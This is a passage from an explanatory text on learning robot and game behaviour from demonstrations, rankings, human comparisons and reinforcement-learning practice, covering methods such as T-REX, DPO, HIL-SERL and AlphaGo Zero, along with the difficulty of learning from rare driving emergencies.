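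Yang and colleagues tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with one expert run of 1,000 steps that recorded situations but not the expert's actions. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a benchmark expert scores 100.

| Method | Expert data | New trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One run, with actions | None | 4.56 |
| GAIL | One run, with actions | 1 million steps | 1.90 |
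| LWAIL with straight-line distance | One run, situations only | 1 million steps | 74.36 |
| LWAIL | One run, situations only | 1 million steps | 99.07 |
| LWAIL | Full expert set (1 million steps) | 1 million steps | 99.65 |

One demonstration worked about as well as the full set of a thousand, which added only 0.6 points. That difference is well within the noise, since changing the amount of random data moved the average by up to five points in no consistent direction.

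LWAIL also used 10,000 random steps to learn its distances and then a million steps of practice, a thousand times the length of the demonstration. At 30 steps per second, that practice would take a real robot more than nine hours of continuous movement, not counting falls. The demonstration replaced a hand-written reward, but the learner still had to learn by trial and error how to earn the reward. GAIL's score shows that practice alone isn't enough either.

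The method has limits even in simulation. When Yang and colleagues added heavy random noise to the robot's actions, its average score fell from 95.77 to 46.17. In a maze with a four-legged robot, LWAIL scored 34.76, below the 44.44 of an older method called SMODICE. The single demonstration also has to come from a good expert with the right body. When it came from a running robot whose torso was half as long, LWAIL scored 24.31 on a task where it normally reaches about 90.

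### Ranking flawed attempts

Suppose the only recordings of a robot trying to leave a room are three failed attempts. In the first it stays in the far corner, in the second it reaches the middle of the room, and in the third it stops just before the doorway. A policy cloned from these attempts would reproduce some mixture of the failures. But if someone ranks the attempts from worst to best, a reward that rises towards the door explains the ranking, and it scores walking through the door higher than any of the three attempts.

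This is the idea behind T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), the method of Brown, Goo and colleagues. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and training adjusts it until better-ranked runs have higher totals. A reward of zero everywhere can't explain any ranking without ties, so that ambiguity disappears at once. To fit the network, they use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in total reward into a probability. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals of two runs, the chance that a person prefers the first is

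$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If two behaviors have equal total rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the totals differ by 1, the behavior with the higher total has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, just as cloning does with recorded actions.

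Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 demonstrations from half-trained RL programs by true score. They trained the reward network on thousands of pairs of short excerpts, without giving it the scores, and then used the learned reward to train an RL program for 50 million frames.

Ranking can be tedious, and prerecorded runs may be too similar to rank. Brown and colleagues addressed this with D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates its own ranked runs. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with increasing proportions of random actions. It ranks the runs with less noise higher, and T-REX then learns a reward from these rankings. The table compares each method's score with that of the best demonstration it had. The two methods started from different demonstrations, so their scores are not comparable with each other.

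| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

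T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX did so in six of these seven and in two simulated robot tasks, where it had a single demonstration. Both papers report the best of three training runs, which overstates typical performance, but many of the margins are large. Unlike the chess models, which outplayed their sources by removing blunders, these methods can reach scores far above any demonstration.

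Extrapolation is still a guess, and it can fail. A reward for distance from the far corner would also fit the ranking of the three robots, but it might send a learner to the wrong wall. On Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long, close games. On Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games.

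D-REX also depends on noise making the clone perform worse. Brown and colleagues found that noise nearly always did so in their tasks, but it would not for every clone. For example, a few random actions could only have helped the robot arm that copied its operator's pause and never moved.

They also prove when a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the best possible discounted total reward and $J_D$ the demonstrator's. If RL finds a policy that behaves like the best one, it is enough that

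$$J^* - J_D > \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of up to 0.01 per step, the demonstrator has to fall short of the best by more than 2 points, on a scale that reaches 100 if each step can earn 1. A poor demonstrator leaves room for an imprecise reward, while a nearly perfect one is hard to improve on.

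#### Using the demonstrators' names

Recordings often come from several people whose skill nobody has measured. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from such data using the one label that usually exists, who made each recording. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good and poor behaviour in different proportions. If 90% of Anna's steps and 10% of Ben's are good, a typical good step is nine times as common in Anna's recordings as in Ben's. A classifier that learns to identify the demonstrator therefore also learns something about quality.

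The recordings alone aren't enough to determine which of the two is skilled, because they would be the same if Ben were the skilled one and "good" and "poor" were swapped. Asking an expert one question resolves this. The program then uses its estimated probability that a step is good as the reward for RL, and keeps revising its estimates as the learner reaches new situations.

In simulated control tasks, this method did about as well as methods trained on only the good steps, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were good. Its main weakness is that it assumes all demonstrators behave poorly in the same way. Real novices tend to make different mistakes, and a classifier can recognise a demonstrator by a harmless habit.

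### Comparing two clips

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. A person can't easily steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape through a backflip, but can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues based a method on such comparisons in 2017, and a lot of later work on language models followed it.

The method runs three processes at once. The policy practises on the current learned reward, a person compares pairs of short clips from that practice, and the program refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The clips last one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. For eight simulated robot tasks, the program learned from 700 human comparisons per task. Each experiment with real people, on these tasks or the Atari games, took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.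 People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and on some tasks training on their comparisons worked better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the comparisons gave more guidance along the way. For the backflip, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports a total of 900 bits of feedback, the most that 900 yes-or-no answers can carry.

Asking people for new comparisons during training is important because the policy keeps reaching situations that earlier comparisons did not cover. It also stops the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

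Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a program that first imitates the demonstrator and then improves using a reward fitted to both kinds of data. The demonstrations help in games where random play rarely scores, including Hero, where T-REX scored nothing. Brown and colleagues object that the program often scored well below its demonstrators despite thousands of comparisons, which they attribute to a part of its training that favours the demonstrator's actions over all others.

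### Why a reward might take less data than a policy

Seven hundred comparisons is very little for a robot with many joints. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. The reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it.
2. People's judgements pin down a simple function sooner than a complicated one.
3. The learner can work out the policy from the reward by trial, without more help from people.
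4. The learned reward stays accurate in the situations those trials reach.

If all four hold, people need to supply only enough data for the simple function, and computation supplies the rest.

The room example shows how much data this can save. If the room is divided into 100 positions with four possible steps at each, there are $4^{100}$ policies that always take the same step in the same place. If the learner knows that the reward is for reaching one particular position, there are only 100 possible rewards. In bounds like Foster and colleagues', the data needed grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 139 for the policies and 4.6 for the rewards, a thirtyfold difference. This comparison favors learning the reward, because it assumes the learner already knows what form the reward takes.

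Brown and colleagues similarly point out that seven comparisons eliminate 99% of the candidate rewards if each comparison rules out a random half of those remaining. But when the reward has 100 adjustable weights, the surviving rewards can still differ from each other almost as much as before, because a ball of candidates that shrinks to 1% of its volume keeps more than 95% of its radius.

As with any reward, trials may be impractical and the reward may not stay accurate, but the most interesting doubt is whether a learned reward is simpler than the policy. Engineers usually build the reward model for a language model from the same network as the policy, with a small change so that it outputs one number. There are then as many candidate rewards as candidate policies, so the counting argument no longer applies.

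### Can a reward model add anything?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) turns this doubt into an objection to learning a reward model at all. The model is computed from people's comparisons, so using it to score the policy's new answers adds no new human input. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, such processing can lose information about what people want but cannot create it. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons would therefore seem better.

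In its simplest form, *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, and trains the policy until preferred answers score higher under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes can end in the same place. Suppose that the reward models on offer are exactly the scores that some policy could produce, that training finds the true optimum at every stage, and that RL includes an entropy bonus. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy that fits the comparisons best. The best-fitting reward for a whole answer $\xi$ is then

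$$\hat{r}(\xi) = \sum_{t} \log \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t) = \log P_{\hat{\pi}}(\xi)$$

where $P_{\hat{\pi}}(\xi)$ is the probability that $\hat{\pi}$ writes that answer. RL with an entropy bonus makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{\hat{r}(\xi)}$, which is $P_{\hat{\pi}}(\xi)$ again. If direct fitting gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, and RL turns these back into 0.6 and 0.4. The result holds for any number of comparisons, so neither more data nor less would separate the two routes.

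#### The detour wins anyway

Their experiments, in which Pythia language models were trained to summarise posts, contradict this. Both routes used the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm (DPO). On the reward route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A reward model could even improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

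Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the result, which suggests that the extra summaries don't help by making the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, so it doesn't seem to depend on reward models learning from a wider variety of comparisons.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Even when the reward model and the policy are the same size, training seems to find a simple reward more easily than the complicated policy that goes with it. RL then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward, a small part of all policies. On this account, learning a reward first does better when what people want is simple to judge, because it builds in that assumption, not because it creates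 information. The policy's own scores don't have this advantage, because a score for each next word has to account for everything that might follow.

Two findings support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one was no better. Reward models also predicted held-out human comparisons more accurately than DPO policies did when both were trained on the same data.

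The account also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, there is hardly any planning for a policy to learn. The reward route gained about 1 percentage point at most.
- **Scoring by ROUGE-L.** This measure counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in one that a person wrote. A judge has to know the person's summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it out. The reward route gained nothing, although further direct training still raised the score a little, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

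GPT-4o supplied the comparisons for the two-word test, but that is unlikely to explain the result, since the advantage had persisted when GPT-4o labeled full summaries. The evidence is good for this task, but it is limited to this task and one family of models. The researchers say only that they failed to refute their explanation.

The results for scarce data are mixed. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, learning a reward kept about the same lead throughout, although the argument from simplicity might suggest that a reward helps most when comparisons are fewest.

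### Raters who are few or disagree

A learned reward is only as good as the judgements it is trained on. Random errors do the least harm. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that a person chooses the better clip then never exceeds 95%, so a careless answer about an obvious pair doesn't distort the reward much.

Brown and colleagues found that T-REX still performed well on a simulated hopping robot when up to about 15% of the comparisons were wrong. For the Atari games, they replaced the true rankings with the judgements of paid online workers. Six workers judged each pair of demonstrations, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about. Depending on the game, between 63% and 88% of the labels were correct. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games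 out of eight, compared with seven when the rankings were perfect.

Majority voting should have produced more than 63% correct labels. If six workers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in about 91% of the pairs that don't end in a tie. The workers in that game were probably either close to guessing or inclined to misjudge the same pairs. Adding workers would help if they were close to guessing, but it wouldn't correct a shared misconception, which the program would learn as part of the reward.

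A team with only one or two raters has a related problem. The raters' answers may be perfectly consistent and still reflect a personal taste, such as a preference for long summaries, and the team can't distinguish that taste from the quality it wanted using the comparisons alone.

The combined preferences of many raters may not fit any reward. Suppose one person ranks three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Fitted to these rankings, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three summaries the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance that either summary in a pair is preferred, although each person has a clear opinion. Swamy and colleagues suggest replacing the reward in such cases with a model that predicts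 the preferred answer in each pair without scoring the answers individually.

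## The cost of trial and error, and what a few demonstrations save

However a team obtains its reward, the learner still has to find, by chance, behaviour that earns some. This is called the *exploration problem*. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each left or right. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a learner that chooses at random opens the lock about once in a million tries. Every other try earns 0, whether it contained one wrong choice or nineteen, so the learner can't tell from its failures what to change. With 40 choices, the odds fall to about one in a trillion.

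A single correct demonstration is enough to open the lock, because it records all 20 choices. Even a flawed demonstration helps a great deal if the learner can also try things out. If one unknown choice in the recording is wrong, a clone never opens the lock, but a learner that changes one recorded choice at a time opens it within 20 tries. If two are wrong, there are 190 pairs to test, compared with about a million possible sequences.

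Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, built a method for this situation that assumes only that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour. The learner starts by imitating the demonstrations, then adds to the set any of its own runs that score higher than the worst run already there, so the examples improve as it learns.

### Rewarding progress

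If the lock clicked after every correct choice, the learner would need at most 21 tries, because each failure would reveal one more correct choice. Adding such signals to a reward is called *reward shaping*. It can encourage the wrong behavior, as in the first section, where a bonus for being near the doorway taught the robot to loiter there.

A safer design rewards the *change* in progress. Let $m(s)$ measure how close situation $s$ is to the goal, from 0 to 1. If each step earns the increase in $m$, the bonuses over a run of $T$ steps add up to

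$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( m(s_{t+1}) - m(s_t) \right) = m(s_T) - m(s_0)$$

When the rewards for each step are added up, only the terms for the start and the end remain. A robot that waits beside the door gets no reward for waiting, and one that steps back and forth loses on each step back what it gained on the step forward.

Someone still has to supply $m$, which is hard for a task such as fitting a part into a socket. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) get it from a cloned policy. The clone predicts the next few movements, the program calculates where these would take the gripper, and the learner receives a bonus for getting closer to that point. The learner chooses its own actions, so a clone that usually fails at the end of a task can still guide the learner at the beginning.

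The target moves every few steps, so the bonuses no longer cancel over a whole run, and a learner could in principle collect them by following the clone without ever finishing. Asayesh and colleagues therefore set the reward for finishing at about 1.5 times the largest total bonus possible in a failed run. This limits the damage but doesn't correct the clone's predictions, and they acknowledge that consistently misleading ones would still bias the learner.

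### What a trial costs

Robot trials take time, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt and watch for trouble. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a robot system, FIND, that avoids much of this work by choosing its next task to suit how the last attempt left the table. In one typical run, it made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to intervene 30 times. At those rates, 1,048,576 tries at the lock would take about 19 months of non-stop practice and about 69,000 interventions.

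Trials can also be dangerous. Asayesh and colleagues counted how often their robot arm left its safety zone or its controller failed. Training the arm on demonstrations before it began practicing greatly reduced these accidents early in practice. One rival method also had few accidents, but partly because it was slower to engage with the task.

Trials in a simulator are quick and harmless, but the policy also learns the simulator's errors, a problem called the *sim-to-real gap*. If simulated cups have slightly too much friction, a policy can learn a grip so light that it drops real ones. A common precaution is to vary friction, weight and other properties at random during training, so that the policy can't rely on any one value.

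Engineers can also build a simulator by training a model on recordings to predict the video that would follow a robot's actions. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that such models are too optimistic because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. The researchers ran the robot's policy on the real tasks, retrained the simulator on the results, including the failures, and then used it to generate more practice. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of which came from the generated trials.

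### Games, where trials are cheap and the score is exact

A simulated board game matches the real game exactly, and the rules determine who won. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used these advantages to train AlphaGo Zero in 2017 without any human games.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network would choose alone. The program plays both sides of the game this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

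Starting from random play, the program completed 4.9 million games in three days. It spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so at 200 moves a game, playing those games one after another would have taken more than twelve years. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. As with the clones that played Pong, better prediction of the expert went with worse play. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because the human-trained network learned from amateur games. In a stronger test, a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master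 by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm but also human games and hand-designed features.

Without people to learn from, the program also learned things in a different order. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variants that nobody had known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that are among the first things human beginners learn.

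Go, like the 20-choice lock, gives a reward only at the end, after a long game. But one player wins even when both play randomly, so self-play produces useful rewards from the first game, and the opponent is always as strong as the learner.

This doesn't work equally well in every game. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, began by cloning human games and then improved through RL. A StarCraft player has to gather resources, build an economy and command an army on a mostly hidden map, choosing from an enormous number of possible commands at each moment. Two players acting at random would hardly ever reach a real battle, so there would be little to learn about strategy from their results. Human games gave AlphaStar a sensible starting point, and its training kept pulling it back towards human play during RL.

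### Demonstrations in the memory, and a person at the controls

Trials are harder to run on robots than in Go, and they don't produce an exact score, so most RL on real robots starts from demonstrations. One way to use demonstrations is to put them in the *replay memory*, where many RL programs store their past steps and rewards and draw samples for training.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind, HIL-SERL. It keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in one memory and the robot's own practice in another, and takes half of every training batch from each. Otherwise the demonstrations would soon make up only a small share of each batch, because the robot accumulates thousands of practice steps. HIL-SERL estimates the value of each action, as in offline RL. The objective doesn't require the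 policy to copy the demonstrations, and the policy drops demonstrated steps when it finds better ones.

The reward comes from a classifier that recognises the finished task in camera images. Collecting its roughly 1,200 training examples usually takes about five minutes. During practice, a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck. These corrections go into both memories, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice memory.

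Luo and colleagues tried this on twelve tasks, including plugging a memory card into a computer and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The robot succeeded in all 100 test attempts at every task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took six. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%. On ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which was given as many demonstrations and trials as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, so the main difference was that HIL-SERL also learned from a reward.

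The RL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for imitation. The discount factor pushes RL policies to finish quickly, while imitation policies reproduce the operator's pace.

A policy that succeeds in all 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Each policy also learned only one task, often with the part already in the gripper. The results show that RL can make a robot very reliable at a narrow job, but not that the robot could handle a different part or workbench.

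Luo and colleagues also took the system apart on three tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| RL with no human help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Learned correction on a clone (200 demonstrations) | 0 | 0 | 97 |
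| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

RL without human help never succeeded, as the lock example would suggest. On the dashboard task, where two arms must work together to lift, turn and fit the dashboard, even 200 demonstrations were not enough without corrections. The likely reason, which also motivates DAgger, is that demonstrations of smooth assembly may never show the situations where the learner gets stuck.

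Later systems use the same approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, starts each of five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with practice and human corrections.

### Cloning first, then practice

Another approach is to clone the demonstrations and then improve the clone with RL. Suppose a clone gets each of the lock's 20 choices right 90% of the time. It then opens the lock in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its tries. The clone still usually fails, but it is a good starting point for RL because it succeeds about once every eight tries instead of once every million.

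This has become a common way to improve *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Z-1* (2026), RL raised the average success rate of a cloned model from 67.4% to 80.6% on 24 simulated tasks. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a learned simulator raised the average success rate from 43.4% to 75.1% on four real tasks.

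The most ambitious example is $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then refined it for each task with further demonstrations, practice and, for some tasks, human corrections.

The method turns RL into a form of cloning with labelled actions. A second network estimates how many steps remain in the task. If the estimate is 100 steps, and 10 steps later it is 80, the robot has gained 10 steps on the forecast. If it is 95 instead, the robot has lost 5. This gain or loss is the *advantage*. The program labels each action "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy to predict all the recorded actions with the label as an additional input. In use, the policy always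 receives the label "positive".

This lets the robot learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related idea in a later model, $\pi_{0.7}$, which also receives information about each recording so that lower-quality data improve the model instead of harming it. However, Amin and colleagues assume that human corrections are good and label them all as positive, so the labels don't filter out an operator's mistakes.

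On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no corrections. Two rounds of 300 trials each raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%, so the improvement came from the reward rather than extra human examples. In a stricter test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. The starting policy often failed this test, but after two rounds of 600 trials it succeeded 97% of the time.

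Assembling boxes needed more practice, with 600 unassisted trials and 360 with human corrections in each round. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that practice made the robot worse. By the end of the second round, the number had doubled.

The system also needs people to judge whether each attempt succeeded and to reset the scene. It explores mostly by trying small variations on what it already does. Amin and colleagues consider this limited exploration reasonable when the cloned policy already acts sensibly, so successful RL again depends on good demonstrations.

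### A small correction to a frozen clone

Retraining a large model through RL is expensive and can make it worse at what it already does well. *Residual RL* leaves the clone unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its actions. If the clone's action calls for moving the gripper 10 millimetres right and the correction is 2 millimetres left, the gripper moves 8 millimetres right. The program can keep the corrections small at first so the robot explores actions close to the clone's, which already nearly work.

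Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, add a step that teaches the new skill to the large model. They let the clone act for a random number of steps, then have the corrected policy take over, and record what follows. They use these recordings, which show how to recover from the clone's own mistakes, for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The process resembles DAgger, but the expert is a policy trained with RL, so no person has to provide labels.

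On three sets of simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 91.8% to 99.2%. On real robot arms, the method reached a 100% success rate, and one robot plugged in and removed a graphics card for an hour without human help. FIND, the system that chooses its own practice tasks, also trains a small correction to a frozen model. It raised the success rate on eight real tasks from 55% to 71.9% and needed no human reward labels during practice.

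In Luo and colleagues' tests, the learned correction succeeded 97% of the time at flipping an object but never on the memory card or dashboard tasks, where the underlying clone was poor. The method's weakness is that a small correction can't fix a clone that goes to the wrong place. The newer systems start from much stronger pretrained models, which probably explains much of their success.

Guidance from a clone can also be temporary. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) occasionally query a pretrained model for a suggested movement early in training. They reward the learner for matching the movement's direction but not its size, and stop querying the model once the learner's reward starts to rise reliably. This cut the number of simulated trials by more than half on several tasks, and the policies they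 tried on a real arm worked without further training.

### What practice added on real robots

In Asayesh and colleagues' hardest task, a robot had to pick up an object and insert it into a rotating socket. All 50 demonstrations used a stationary socket. A policy cloned from them succeeded in 60% of attempts with a stationary socket and 10% with a rotating one. After about three hours of practice in gradually harder stages, the robot succeeded in 100% and 90%, respectively. It had therefore learned to follow a moving target, which no demonstration showed, though the evidence comes from only two training runs.

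| Study and task | Human input | Practice | Without RL practice | With RL practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, twelve tasks | 20–30 demonstrations per task for most tasks, plus corrections | 1–2.5 hours for most tasks | 49.7% | 100% |
| Asayesh and colleagues, rotating socket | 50 demonstrations | About 3 hours | 10% | 90% |
| *Find Something You Can't Do*, eight tasks | A pretrained model; 30 rescues in one run | 6 hours in that run | 55% | 71.9% |
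| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | A pretrained model and demonstrations | 600 trials | Starting speed | 50% more items per hour |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | The same, plus corrections in 720 trials | 1,920 trials | Starting speed | Twice as many boxes per hour |

The tasks and robots differ too much to rank the methods from these rows, but the amounts of practice are very small. A few hours are enough when demonstrations or a pretrained model have already brought the robot close to success. The results with no human help suggest that the same amount of practice would otherwise achieve nothing.

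The number of demonstrations is also small, but a pretrained model has already been trained on many more from other robots and tasks. Cowling's comparison of 12 to 200 demonstrations showed that pretraining can matter a great deal when a new task has few demonstrations.

### Why robots practise walking and copy handling

Companies still use the two methods for different tasks. Gordon (2026), in *China's robotics sector is split on how to best train machines*, reports that most humanoid makers collect demonstrations by having people steer robots through tasks, and use RL mainly for walking and balance. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes supervised fine-tuning as the default way to adapt these models to a particular robot, although RL on working robots has recently become practical at scale.

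Walking suits RL because the reward is easy to write and constant: a program can measure at every moment whether the robot is upright and moving at the right speed. The simulation is also manageable, since engineers already know the robot's weight and joints and mostly need to add the ground. Walking is also hard to demonstrate by remote control, because an operator can't adjust a dozen leg joints fast enough to keep the robot from falling.

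Handling objects reverses each of these conditions. An operator can guide an arm and gripper through a task fairly easily, but a formula for a well-folded shirt is hard to write. Simulation is also difficult because cloth bends, liquids spill, and an error of a millimetre can stop a plug from going in. Guo, Lee and colleagues found that learned simulators have trouble reproducing such small details of contact. A robot can use one walking policy almost everywhere, but each new object it handles may need its own simulation and reward.

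The division has exceptions. Moroncelli and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation, and the real-robot results above all involve handling objects. Those results suggest that imitation is the usual way to begin such tasks, and that RL is increasingly used to make robots fast and reliable at them.

### The argument in Macau

Two founders of Chinese robotics companies disagreed about the value of human examples at a *Fortune* conference in Macau on December 2, 2026. According to Gordon, Tianlan Shao of Mech-Mind Robotics said it was "a hoax that robots learn from human behavior". He said that 99% of the ability behind impressive robot performances does not come from copying people, and pointed out that chess programs turned out not to need human games. Michael Hsu of PaXini AI replied that learning from recorded human actions is the "fastest way" to train a machine and called RL "a very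 slow way".

Tianlan Shao is right about chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from random settings and learned by playing itself. But chess offers millions of free trials and an exact result. A robot fitting a car dashboard has neither, and Luo and colleagues' robot never managed the task without human help. Shao's figure of 99% may be more accurate for dancing and backflips, which depend heavily on balance, than for work with the hands.

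Hsu's claim holds for the start of training, when a few dozen demonstrations can spare a robot months of random attempts. It holds less well afterwards, since HIL-SERL overtook imitation learning that had comparable human help after only a few hours of practice. More demonstrations may not have closed that gap. On the object-flipping task, a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations succeeded 47% of the time, and one cloned from 200 succeeded 46%.

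Both men also have products to sell. Mech-Mind supplies 3D vision systems and software for industrial robots, and PaXini makes touch sensors. The answer also matters for the network of state-backed centres China has built, where workers guide humanoids through mock kitchens and care rooms to record demonstrations. If RL keeps reducing the number of examples each task needs, the centres' most useful recordings may be those of robots recovering from mistakes.

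## Rare situations in driving

Companies that build self-driving cars can record millions of miles of ordinary traffic, but hardly any of it shows a car about to crash.

In an early American study, 102 people drove cars fitted with recording equipment for a year, covering about 2 million miles in 43,000 hours. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* counts 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes with complete records. In a near-crash, the driver avoids a crash by suddenly braking, steering or accelerating. If the critical part of each event lasts ten seconds, the 828 events total 2.3 hours, or about 0.005% of the recordings.

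Those 2.3 hours aren't all good examples either. *Crashing Left vs. Right* counts 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes in a larger study called SHRP 2, so 39% of the recorded emergencies ended in a crash. Some of those drivers probably couldn't have avoided crashing, but a clone would copy the ones who braked too late along with the ones who reacted well.

Emergencies are also harder to copy than ordinary driving. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The driver should go if the oncoming car slows down but stop if it is slightly faster. Neural networks tend to give similar answers in similar situations, so they need many examples on both sides of the boundary between going and stopping. Cao and colleagues cloned an aggressive driving style and a timid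 one, each easy to learn from a few demonstrations, and used RL to decide when to switch between them.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, calculate how much rarity slows learning. Each training step estimates the gradient from a batch of data. Suppose only one sample in a million shows an emergency, and the ordinary samples contribute as much as any others but average to zero. The variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary samples, and matching that precision by adding data would take at least a million times as much data. The argument applies to RL as well as imitation, because a learner practising in ordinary simulated traffic seldom meets an emergency, and meets even fewer as its policy gets safer.

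### Adding a reward to imitation

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried two remedies together, training on hard cases and adding a reward. They used data from the robotaxi company Waymo, covering more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. The data were cut into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing.

To find hard cases, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planning programs would have a collision or near miss if it drove a segment in simulation. They ran the classifier on 4 million other segments, picked out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%, and divided each group into training and test segments.

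Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with an RL algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the objective is

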